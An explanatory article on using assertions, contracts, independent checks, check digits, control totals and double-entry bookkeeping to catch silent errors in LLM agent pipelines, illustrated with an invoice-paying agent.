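# Assertions and invariants for detecting silent errors in AI agent pipelines

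## Silent failures and the idea of failing fast

An AI agent is a program that calls a large language model (a system trained to generate text in reply to text) and acts on the reply. With a chatbot, a person reads the reply and decides what to do with it, but in an agent the program does much of this. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as ordinary programs that delegate parts of their logic to a model. The model replaces the parser that older software would call to extract what the user wants, and the dispatcher it would call to pick the next tool.

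A tool is a function that the program offers to the model, such as a database search or a bank transfer. The model cannot run the tool itself, so it outputs a tool call, which contains the function's name and the values to pass. The harness is the code around the model that builds its input, runs the tool calls and returns the results to it. A pipeline is a series of such steps, each using what the earlier ones produced.

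An agent that books and pays a company's invoices might receive one for two items, at 1,200 and 350. The net total is 1,550, and 20% tax adds 310, for a gross total of 1,860. First, the model copies the figures and the supplier's name into a record. The second step looks up the name in the company's supplier register to find the supplier number and the bank account linked to it. The third step posts an entry to the ledger, and the fourth instructs the bank to pay. If the model copies 1,860 as 1,680 and there are no further checks, the ledger and the bank both accept the figure because it is a valid amount. The program raises no exception, which is the signal that it cannot continue. The supplier receives 180 too little, and the company finds out when the payment reminder arrives.

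A silent failure is a wrong result delivered with no error, exception or warning. A loud failure is one that the surrounding program can detect, such as an exception or a rejected call. A check is any test that runs while the system is operating and accepts or rejects a value, a call or a sequence of calls. Checks are used to turn silent failures into loud ones.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a component delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

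In the invoice example, the fault might be a blurred scan, and the error is the figure 1,680 in the record. The failure occurs when the reading step passes that record on. The error then spreads because one component's failure is an external fault for the next. The ledger code has no bug, yet its state now contains a wrong entry. Many errors have no effect, since the program may overwrite the bad value or never use it. A misread fax number on the same invoice, for example, would harm nobody.

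Avižienis and colleagues also divide failures into signaled and unsignaled ones, and their unsignaled failure is the silent failure of the invoice agent. (Their own term "silent failure" means something else, a component that delivers nothing at all.)

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, traced one silent failure through a personal-assistant agent in daily use. A logging bug saved the text of a web server's error page into a cache. A model later in the pipeline received error messages instead of news and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models). The user received the analysis as a routine digest. Every test had passed, and the case was one of 22 silent incidents that Wu documented in eight weeks. A conventional parser would probably have thrown an exception when given the error page,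 but a language model accepts any text, so the fault produced a fluent article instead of a crash.

### Stopping near the cause

The opposite design is a component that stops when it fails. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, built their method on a processor that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects become visible. A year later, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, Schneider explained that other processors must also be able to detect the halt, and that part of the halted processor's storage must survive for them to read, so that they can take over its work. He wanted to prevent healthy machines from acting on a broken machine's corrupted data.

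A service needs more machines to tolerate components that keep running after they fail than to tolerate components that stop. Suppose a service runs on several copies of a machine and has to survive t failures. If failed machines stop, t + 1 copies are enough, since any answer that arrives is correct. If a failed machine may output anything, which is called a Byzantine failure, the service needs 2t + 1 copies and a majority vote, as Schneider explains in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990). Surviving a single failure then takes three machines instead of two.

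A language model is like a machine that keeps running after a fault. If it misreads 1,860 as 1,680, it returns the wrong number just as fluently, and nothing in the reply marks the error. Voting is also hard to apply to language models because it relies on copies that fail independently. Three runs of one model on the same blurred scan can repeat the same misreading.

Real processors are not fail-stop either, and Schneider thought most were not even good approximations. He proposed approximating a fail-stop processor by running the same program on k + 1 machines, comparing what they tried to write to shared storage, and halting them all if they disagreed. If no more than k machines fail, at least one still works correctly, and its output will differ from any wrong write. The comparison takes place between the unreliable machines and anything their output could damage. An agent's harness occupies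 the same position and can hold back a figure or a tool call in the same way.

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, applied the idea to software under the name fail-fast. A software module should either function correctly or detect the fault, signal failure and stop. Programs do this by checking their inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures "as a matter of course", which shortens the delay between a fault and its detection. Gray had studied failure reports from more than 2,000 installations of Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. He guessed that several thousand bugs remained in Tandem's 4 million lines of code, yet software stopped a given system only about once in 50 years. Failing fast does not fully explain this figure, because Tandem's systems also kept spare processes ready to take over, and customers under-reported faults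 in their own software. Still, the figures suggest that a system can keep running despite many faults if few of them spread.

*Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) gives programmers the same advice for everyday work. Software that automatically works around its errors ends up "failing in mysterious ways later on", so it should fail immediately and visibly. If the agent in Wu's case had raised an exception on the error page, the user would have missed one digest, and the log would have shown which web request went wrong.

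Gray defines reliability as not doing the wrong thing, and availability as doing the right thing within the specified time. An agent that halts on a doubtful invoice gives up some availability and pays late. For payments this is usually a good tradeoff, since a late transfer can go out tomorrow and a wrong one may be hard to get back. A database engineer interviewed in ACM Queue similarly recommended failing fast in systems that keep persistent state, where it can be "very dangerous" to continue without understanding what has gone wrong.

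### Assertions, triples and contracts

To stop at an error, a program needs a statement of what ought to be true at that point. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached such statements to the flow of a program, so that every connection between commands carries a proposition that must hold whenever execution takes that path. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted the method from flowcharts to program text and gave it a notation. Its modern form is the Hoare triple:

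```
{P} C {Q}
```

Read aloud: if P is true before the command C starts, then Q will be true when C has finished. P is the precondition, the condition that must hold before the call, and Q is the postcondition, which the result or the state after the call must satisfy. A line from an invoice program makes an easy case:

```
{true}  gross := net + tax  {gross = net + tax}
```

After a program sets gross to net plus tax, gross equals net plus tax, whatever the values were before. This seems obvious, but it can also be proved from the program's text. By Hoare's rule for assignments, whatever must be true of the variable afterwards must be true of the expression beforehand. Replacing gross with net + tax in the postcondition gross = net + tax gives net + tax = net + tax, which always holds. This proves the postcondition for every invoice the company receives, without running the program.

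Now let a model supply the figure:

```
{true}  gross := model("copy the gross total from this invoice")
        {gross = the gross total printed on the invoice}
```

This kind of proof does not work for a model call, because the program's text contains only a request for a reply, with no formula to substitute. The reply can vary from run to run or change because of wording in the invoice. Tests can sample this behaviour but cannot establish it. Weng and colleagues conclude that the postcondition of a model call "never holds by construction; it holds only where the program checks it". Only 5.3% of the 496 call sites they examined in open-source agents met their whole contract.

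A runtime check restores part of the proof. In Hoare's triple, Q has to describe the results only if the program terminates successfully. If the harness tests the model's reply against a condition and raises an exception whenever the condition is false, then the condition is true on every run that continues past the test, whatever the model did. However, the harness must be able to compute the condition. It cannot compute "equals the total printed on the invoice", because reading the invoice is the model's job, so it can only test conditions on values it can get some other way.

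An unchecked call also weakens the guarantees of every step after it. A pipeline relies on Hoare's rule of composition, which joins two steps into one correct program when the postcondition of the earlier step is the precondition of the later one. If the reading step does not guarantee a correct record, a proof that the ledger code posts correct records correctly is still valid, but it no longer establishes that the ledger entry is correct.

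In programming practice, an assertion is a check that a stated condition holds at a particular point in a program. Hoare (2003), in *Assertions*, describes assertions more strictly, as formulas placed where their evaluation "will always be true". That description suits code that has been proved correct, but after a model call the formula will sometimes be false, which is why it needs to be evaluated at run time. Preconditions and postconditions apply to a particular call, while an invariant must hold throughout, whatever correct steps the program has taken. In the company's books, for example, the bank balance must equal the opening balance plus receipts less payments, however many invoices the agent has processed.

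Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, credits Floyd and Hoare and turns this logic into a working method for programmers. He compares a function call to a customer hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package is too heavy or the customer hasn't paid. In software, the caller must satisfy the precondition and the called function must satisfy the postcondition. A failed precondition therefore points to a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition to a bug in the called function.

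Contrary to Gray's advice, Meyer concluded from this that once a contract has assigned each condition to one party, a second check by the other only adds code, and with it more things that can go wrong. This is a good argument for two ordinary functions, but it depends on a programmer repairing the party at fault after a violation, and a model has no faulty line of code to repair. When a model fills in the arguments of a tool call, it is the caller, and a contract cannot ensure that it meets the precondition. Gray's practice of checking all inputs suits that case better, with the harness doing the checking.

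### Five errors on one invoice

The correct record for the example has items of 1,200 and 350, a net total of 1,550, tax of 310 and a gross total of 1,860. The agent should post it once and pay it once, to the supplier that sent it. Five errors make the record, posting or payment wrong in different ways.

- **(a) The total arrives as text.** The record holds the characters "1,860" where the ledger expects a number. A person would read it correctly. A program might refuse it, or convert it by the rules of a country where the comma marks the decimals, and get a little under two.
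- **(b) The model copies the gross total as 1,680.** It has swapped two digits. The items, the net total and the tax are all correct.
- **(c) The agent pays the invoice twice.** The bank's confirmation is slow, say, and the model issues the payment call again. Each payment, taken alone, has the right amount and the right recipient.
- **(d) The right sum goes to another genuine supplier.** The register holds two companies with similar names and the model picks the wrong one. The supplier number exists, the bank account is real, and the amount is 1,860.
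- **(e) The model misreads 1,200 as 1,100 and recomputes every other figure to agree.** The net total becomes 1,450, the tax 290 and the gross total 1,740, so the supplier receives 120 too little. This is less far-fetched than it sounds. A language model generates a record piece by piece, each figure depending on those before it, and one misread item can pull the rest along.

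## What a check can detect in principle

Whether a check catches any of these five errors depends on what it compares the record with. Some notation helps here. For an input x, such as one scanned invoice, let R(x) be the set of correct outputs and A(x) the set of outputs that the check accepts. R(x) has a single member if the task is to copy a printed total, and many if the task is to write a polite payment query. A perfect check would have A(x) = R(x). Real checks deviate from this in two directions (the backslash means "without"):

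```
escapes        A(x) \ R(x)    accepted but wrong
false alarms   R(x) \ A(x)    correct but rejected
```

Coverage is the share of wrong outputs that the check rejects. Suppose the invoice agent produces 100 records, and an accountant later compares every one with the paper:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 88 | 2 (false alarms) | 90 |
| Wrong records | 3 (escapes) | 7 | 10 |
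| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The check catches 7 of the 10 wrong records, a coverage of 70%, and raises a false alarm on 2 of the 90 correct ones, about 2.2%. It reduces the share of wrong records going to the ledger from 10% to about 3.3% (3 of 91). Coverage means little without the false alarm rate, because a check that rejects every record has 100% coverage.

Coverage also depends on which errors the model tends to make. A rule that net total plus tax must equal the gross total would catch nearly every case in which a fault replaced the gross total with a random amount. The rule catches a much smaller share of errors from a model that keeps its figures consistent even when they are wrong.

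A check is exact if every correct result passes it, given stated assumptions. R(x) then lies entirely inside A(x), so the check raises no false alarms.

### Why a check needs independent information

What an exact check can catch follows from a short argument:

1. A check reaches its verdict from the output and some other information, such as the input, another field of the record, a database entry or a limit that a programmer wrote down.
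2. An exact check has to accept every combination of output and information that a correct run could produce.
3. Some errors change the output and the information together, and the result is a combination that a correct run could have produced from a different input. An exact check accepts these errors.

A check relies on redundancy, meaning information that overlaps with the output. It can catch an error only if the error does not change all of that information to match. The redundancy is dependable only if the component that made the error did not also produce it.

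The sum rule requires the items to add up to the net total, and the net total and tax to add up to the gross total. In error (b), the net total and tax still add up to 1,860, but the gross total is 1,680, so the rule rejects the record. This was partly luck, because the same model copied all the figures and its slip could have affected more than one of them.

In error (e), the slip carries through to a gross total of 1,740, and every sum is correct. A flawless model would produce the same record for an invoice whose first item did cost 1,100. A harness that has only the record cannot distinguish the two cases, so it could reject (e) only by also rejecting the genuine invoice for 1,740.

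An independent reading of the printed total reveals the error. Many invoices arrive as PDF files with searchable text, so ordinary code can find the amount next to "Total due" without calling the model. The code finds 1,860 but the record has 1,740, so the harness holds the payment. Asking the model for the printed total in the same reply, after it has written down the items, would not help, because it may calculate 1,740 instead of copying the printed figure.

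Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, measured how much the extra information matters. Their agents asked a catalog how many records matched certain conditions, and the catalog returned well-formed but wrong counts. Without any guard, the agents answered wrongly in 74.0% of these runs. Adding a judge (a second language model that rates results) without outside evidence lowered this only to 70.8%, even though the harness blocked whatever the judge rejected. When the judge also received the results of further queries to the catalog, the figure fell to 6.1%. With that evidence, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs (its coverage) and 13.9% of the runs with no fault.

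### Consistency and truth

The sum rule tests whether a record is consistent, meaning that its fields agree with each other. A record is true if it agrees with something outside itself, in this case the paper invoice. A record with error (e) passes the sum rule because it is consistent, even though it is false.

A check can also reject a faithful copy. Suppliers make arithmetic mistakes, and an invoice may list a net total of 1,550, tax of 310 and a gross total of 1,870. A record with those figures fails the sum rule. The rejection is a false alarm if the task is to copy the invoice, but it is right if the task is to establish what the company owes, because someone should ask the supplier. The designer has to decide what belongs in R(x) before anyone can measure a check's coverage.

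### Range limits as prior knowledge

A range limit is itself the other information that a value is checked against. A rule that a gross total must lie between 0 and 50,000 uses no input except the total, but someone who knew what the company usually buys wrote the limit into the program before the invoice arrived, so no misreading of the invoice can alter it. The same is true of a declared type. The ledger can reject the text "1,860" in error (a) because a programmer decided beforehand that the field holds a number.

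This kind of knowledge is independent of the model, but it includes little about any particular invoice. A(x) is the same set for every x, so an exact range limit can only reject amounts that would be wrong on any invoice the company might receive. It catches 1,860 misread as 186,000 but misses 1,860 misread as 1,680. A tighter limit catches more errors but can raise a false alarm on a genuine invoice for an unusually large order.

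### A second program or model as the check

To get independent information about each invoice, the harness makes a second model call to read the scan again and rejects the record if the two readings differ. The coverage of this comparison is 1 − s, where s is the chance that the second reading repeats the first one's error, given that the first is wrong. If the two readings failed independently, s would be tiny, because the second would repeat the error only by coincidence.

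In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. Engineers once hoped that versions written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

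Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same test is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that no program fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does, both calculated from the individual failure rates. That comes to about 127 tests in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests, and eight programs failed at once on two of them.

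About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson noted that their result came from a single problem and showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

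*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115 if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the specification required.

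A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The voting mostly removed errors peculiar to one program, while shared errors remained. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The averages imply that the others failed on about 416 inputs each, close to the maximum of 419.

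When two programs fail on the same input, comparing their outputs still catches the error if the wrong outputs differ. The value of s therefore depends on how often the wrong outputs match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* for 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Two readings of an amount can differ in far more ways than two answers to a multiple-choice question, so s may well be lower for invoices, though not where a blurred scan misleads both programs.

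Adding more models gives diminishing returns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, and estimated that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With ρ = 0.21, the standard formula for n equally correlated quantities, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same figure for ten judges and approaches a limit of 1/0.21, or just under five, as more are added. Using a different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated grader.

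A second call can therefore raise coverage, but by an amount that must be measured on invoices with known contents. Where a purchase order exists, it is a better source because the company wrote it before the invoice arrived, so a smudge on the scan can't change it.

### Checking for less than the cost of computing

Sometimes the input contains enough information to test the output with less work than redoing the task. Matrix multiplication is the classic case. Let A and B be matrices, which here are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. Each entry of the product AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, term by term, and adding the results. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications.

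Freivalds published a faster way to test a claimed product C in 1977, which McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe. The checker picks a column r of n random zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with Cr. If C = AB, the two always agree. A small case shows what happens when C is wrong:

```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    AB = [19 22]    claimed C = [19 22]
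    [3 4]        [7 8]         [43 50]                [44 49]
```

The bottom row of C contains two errors, one too high by 1 and one too low by 1. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 44) | reject |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 49) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | accept |

The choice (1, 1) compares row sums, like a bookkeeper's control total, and misses the two errors because they cancel out. Two of the four choices reveal the errors, so one round has a probability of one half of detecting that this C is wrong.

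University of Washington's *Lecture 13* shows that one half is also the worst case for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d. With every other number in r held fixed, changing the number that multiplies d from 0 to 1 changes one entry of Dr by d, so at most one of the two values can make that entry zero. Dr is therefore nonzero for at least half of all choices of r, and the checker rejects C for those choices.

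Repeating the check with fresh random numbers lowers the chance of missing an error. After k rounds on n × n matrices, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, and the rounds take about kn² steps in total (UIUC course slides, 2019). Twenty rounds bring the bound below one in a million, and a correct product always passes. For n = 1,000, one round takes three million multiplications and twenty rounds take 60 million, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

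Faster methods of multiplication exist, but in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If the proof is correct, even the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps. A round of Freivalds's test takes only about n², so for large matrices checking a product would take fewer steps than any way of computing it.

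The test fits the argument about independence. A and B come from the input, and the checker draws r only after it has received C, so a faulty multiplication program cannot have adjusted its errors to r. The error bound therefore holds for every wrong product, whatever caused the error.

### Program checkers and why most agent tasks lack them

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such tests. Blum's definition, as Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, state it, concerns a function f and any program P that is meant to compute it. Given an input x and a number k, a program checker for f must do the following:

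- If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The definition requires coverage close to 100% against every possible faulty program, and almost no false alarms for a correct one. A checker could trivially meet this definition by running another program, known to be correct, and comparing the results. To exclude this, Kompella and Adleman require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that computes f, not counting the time P takes.

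The checker can call P on other inputs and test whether the answers are consistent. Kompella and Adleman do this for powers modulo m, the remainders left after dividing powers by m. Suppose P returns 5 for 3⁴ modulo 7, when the right answer is 4. The checker picks another exponent, say 2, and calls P for 3² and 3⁶, which are 2 and 1 modulo 7. Since 3⁴ × 3² = 3⁶, the product of P's first two answers should leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. But 5 × 2 = 10 leaves 3, so P has a bug. This method works only if P is right for most exponents, which their checker tests first. A harness can check a tool similarly by sending it related queries and testing whether the answers are consistent.

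Ordinary code can check some steps in an agent pipeline completely and with little computation. If the agent sorts invoices by due date, the code can confirm the order in one pass. The code must also compare the invoice numbers with the original list, since a list with an invoice missing can still be in order.

A program checker needs a function f that defines the correct answer for every input. Most tasks that an agent delegates to a model don't meet this requirement. For some, such as "summarise this dispute with the supplier", nobody can write f down. For others, the answer depends on facts outside the input. In error (d), for example, the invoice may not show which of two companies with similar names sent the goods.

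Reading a scan has a right answer, which is the figures on the paper, but no known identity relates the reading of one scan to the reading of another in the way that 3⁴ × 3² = 3⁶ relates powers of 3. The obvious complete check is to read the scan again with a reader known to be correct, but the definition excludes this trivial checker, and if the company had such a reader, it would use it instead of the model.

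McConnell and colleagues recommend certifying algorithms, which return a witness along with their output. A witness is extra information that makes the output easy to verify. For example, a program that searches a sorted list for a value and doesn't find it can return the two neighbouring entries that the value would fall between. Anyone who trusts that the list is sorted can then confirm the answer by looking only at those two entries.

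An invoice agent could return the line of text from which it took the total. If the invoice is a PDF with searchable text, the harness can look for that line and compare its amount with the reported total. If the invoice is a scan, the harness has no text to search, and the quoted line comes from the same model that may have misread the page.

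## Check digits, control totals and double-entry bookkeeping

Long before language models, banks and bookkeepers added redundancy to their records to catch clerks' copying errors. A check digit helps detect errors in a single number, a control total in a batch of records, and double-entry bookkeeping in a whole ledger. An invoice agent's harness can run all three checks in a few lines of ordinary code.

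### The Luhn check digit

A check digit is an extra digit that the issuer calculates from the other digits and adds to the end of a number. Hans Peter Luhn, an IBM researcher, patented the best-known method in 1960, and all mainstream credit card numbers use it, according to Scientific American's *The Math Trick Hidden in Your Credit Card Number*.

Suppose the company gives each supplier a five-digit number plus a Luhn digit, and one supplier's five digits are 63092. The program doubles every second digit, starting with the last one. If doubling gives a two-digit result, it adds the two digits, so 6 becomes 12 and then 3.

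```
digit           6    3    0    9    2
doubled?       yes   no  yes   no  yes
contribution    3    3    0    9    4      sum = 19
```

The check digit raises the sum to the next multiple of 10. Here it is 1, so the full number is 630921. When the model passes a supplier number to a tool, the harness repeats the sum with the check digit included and rejects the call if the total is not a multiple of 10.

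What this catches follows from the contribution of each digit:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution when doubled | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Effect of doubling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The contributions in the second row are all different, and so are those of the digits that the program does not double. Replacing one digit with another therefore changes the total by 1 to 9. The total is then no longer a multiple of 10, so the method catches every single-digit error.

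Swapping two neighbouring digits moves the doubling from one to the other, so the total changes by the difference between their entries in the bottom row. Those entries run from −4 to 4, so the change can never reach 10. The swap goes undetected only if the two entries are equal, which for different digits happens only with 0 and 9. The method therefore accepts 639021 in place of 630921, but it catches any swap of neighbours other than 0 and 9.

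For any five leading digits, exactly one final digit works. A number made up at random therefore passes one time in ten.

### Human copying errors and better codes

The Dutch mathematician Verhoeff (1969) counted the mistakes people make. His largest sample held 12,112 errors in six-digit numbers from the daily work of a clearing institute, which settles payments between accounts. That sample leaves out cases where someone dropped or added a digit.

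| Error | Example | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | 4 becomes 6 | 9,574 | 79.0% |
| Neighbours swapped | 63 becomes 36 | 1,237 | 10.2% |
| Digits swapped across a third | 630 becomes 036 | 99 | 0.8% |
| Pair of equal digits misread | 33 becomes 88 | 67 | 0.6% |
| Sound-alikes | 13 becomes 30 | 59 | 0.5% |
| All others | | 1,076 | 8.9% |

Luhn's method catches nearly all the errors in the first two rows, which make up 89% of the sample. It catches none in the third, because it treats digits two places apart the same way and addition ignores their order.

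Verhoeff replaced addition with an operation in which order matters. A regular pentagon has ten symmetries, five rotations and five reflections, so each decimal digit can stand for one of them. Rotating the pentagon and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. Verhoeff combined these symmetries with a reshuffling of the digits that depends on their position. The resulting check digit catches all single-digit errors and all swaps of adjacent digits, which other writers had published supposed proofs was impossible. His best codes also catch about 94% of swaps of two digits that have one digit between them.

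In 2004 H. Michael Damm found a method that gives the same two guarantees with a single ten-by-ten table and no separate rule for each position. When people copy numbers, the gain over Luhn is small because the errors Luhn misses are rare.

A language model's errors may be distributed differently from a person's. Verhoeff attributed sound-alike errors to the way people say numbers aloud, and errors in pairs of equal digits partly to a finger resting on the wrong key. When a model loses the supplier number and generates a plausible one instead, the mistake is closer to what he called a random error. No code catches random errors better than another with the same redundancy, and a single check digit catches about nine in ten of them.

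### Valid numbers that are still wrong

In error (d), the wrong supplier's number is genuine and has a correct check digit, so it passes the check. Verhoeff called such errors immune because somebody who copies the wrong number correctly also copies its check digit correctly.

He used them to argue against adding ever more digits. If 50 of a day's 100 errors are immune to check digits, one digit leaves about 55 errors undetected and a second lowers that to 50.5. The second digit adds as much redundancy as the first but catches only 4.5 more errors.

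An invented number can also pass. Luhn's rule is public and simple, so a model can make up five digits and calculate a matching sixth. Scientific American notes that the test can prove a card number invalid but can't prove it valid.

A lookup in the supplier register catches most invented numbers. If the company has 400 suppliers, only 400 of the 100,000 possible five-digit numbers are in use, so a random number with a correct check digit has a 1 in 250 chance of belonging to a real supplier. The lookup doesn't catch error (d), because both suppliers are in the register.

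### Control totals for batches

A check digit cannot show that a whole record is missing. To detect that, bookkeepers count the records in a batch and add up their amounts before handing the batch over, and the recipient repeats the calculation. Bookkeepers may also add up a field whose sum has no meaning, such as the account numbers. This sum is called a hash total and is used only for comparison.

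US banks exchange wages, bills and other transfers in files that follow rules set by Nacha. Nacha's *ACH File Details* lists the control fields at the end of each batch: the number of entries, the total debits, the total credits and an "entry hash". The entry hash is the sum of the first eight digits of every receiving bank's routing number, which identifies the bank. The whole file ends with similar totals. According to Nacha's *ACH File Overview*, their purpose is to ensure that the file "was generated correctly".

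If the entry hash has more than ten digits, the program drops the extra digits from the left, according to American Riviera Bank's description of the format. This barely weakens the check, because changing one eight-digit number shifts the sum by less than 100 million, which always changes the last ten digits.

Suppose the invoice agent prepares three payments, with the bank numbers shortened to four digits:

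| Payment | Bank | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2107 | 1,860 |
| B | 3312 | 940 |
| C | 1145 | 2,300 |
| **Control totals: 3 entries** | **6564** | **5,100** |

Different faults disturb different totals:

| Fault | Entries | Hash total | Amount total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is missing | **2** | **3252** | **4,160** |
| A appears twice | **4** | **8671** | **6,960** |
| A appears twice and B is missing | 3 | **5359** | **6,020** |
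| A's amount becomes 1,680 | 3 | 6564 | **4,920** |
| A's bank becomes 2170 | 3 | **6627** | 5,100 |
| A and B exchange amounts | 3 | 6564 | 5,100 |
| A's account number changes, but not its bank | 3 | 6564 | 5,100 |

Bold figures differ from the control totals. The last two faults go undetected because a sum does not show which amount belongs to which bank, and the entry hash does not include account numbers. Error (d) also goes undetected if both suppliers use the same bank. A company could close that gap by adding its own hash total over account numbers.

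The totals help only if the harness calculates them before the model handles the data. If the harness counts the payments in the finished file, the count will match the file even when the model has skipped an invoice. It should count the approved invoices in the queue and add up their amounts from a source the model did not write, such as the purchase orders.

Error (c), the double payment, shows up in the totals if both payments are in one batch, but not if the second goes out in a new file, because each file's totals are then correct. Nacha requires a bank to give each file it submits on a given day a different identifier, which makes a file sent twice recognisable. A new file that pays an old invoice again has a new identifier, so it passes this check.

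### Double entry and the trial balance

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, with total debits equal to total credits. A debit, entered in the left column of an account, increases what the company owns or spends. A credit, entered in the right column, increases what the company owes, what it earns or what its owners have put in.

For the example invoice, assuming that the company can reclaim the tax, the agent posts one entry when the invoice arrives and another when it pays:

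```
                             Debit     Credit
Invoice    Purchases         1,550
           Reclaimable tax     310
           Supplier                     1,860

Payment    Supplier          1,860
           Bank                         1,860
```

The trial balance is a list of the balances of all accounts. If every entry balances, the two columns must have the same total. For a company that began with 10,000 from its owners and has received this one invoice but not yet paid it, the list looks like this:

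| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10,000 | |
| Purchases | 1,550 | |
| Reclaimable tax | 310 | |
| Supplier | | 1,860 |
| Owners' capital | | 10,000 |
| **Total** | **11,860** | **11,860** |

After the payment, the supplier's balance is zero, the bank balance is 8,140 and both columns total 10,000.

In error (b), the agent posts 1,680 to the supplier's account instead of 1,860, and the credits fall short of the debits by 180. A bookkeeper would suspect swapped digits, because 180 is divisible by 9. Swapping neighbouring digits a and b changes a number by (10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b), multiplied by a power of ten if they aren't the last two digits. This is only a clue, since one number in nine is divisible by 9 anyway.

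The payment entry offers no such protection. It has one amount, which the software writes on both sides, so the entry balances whether the amount is 1,680 or 1,860. The same happens to the invoice entry if the posting tool takes the net total and tax from the model and calculates the supplier's credit itself. The books then always balance, so the trial balance can't detect the model's errors.

### Errors that leave the books in balance

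Accounting courses teach six kinds of error that a trial balance does not reveal. An invoice agent can make every one of them:

| Error | An agent's version |
|---|---|
| Omission | A PDF contains two invoices and the model reads only the first. The second has neither a debit nor a credit. |
| Wrong account | The model credits 1,860 to the wrong supplier, as in error (d). |
| Wrong principle | The items are machines that the company will use for years, but the model records them as everyday purchases instead of equipment. |
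| Wrong original amount | The model misreads an item and posts 1,450 and 290 against 1,740, as in error (e). |
| Reversal | The model takes the invoice for a refund and swaps the debits and credits. The supplier now appears to owe the company 1,860. |
| Compensating errors | The model posts 1,560 to purchases and 300 to tax. One is 10 too high, the other 10 too low. |

Posting the same invoice twice also leaves the books in balance. In all these cases, both sides of the entry come from the same mistaken reading or decision, so they agree. The supplier's monthly statement would expose the omission, the wrong amount and the reversal, because the supplier keeps its own books. It would not show that the company had recorded a machine as an everyday purchase.

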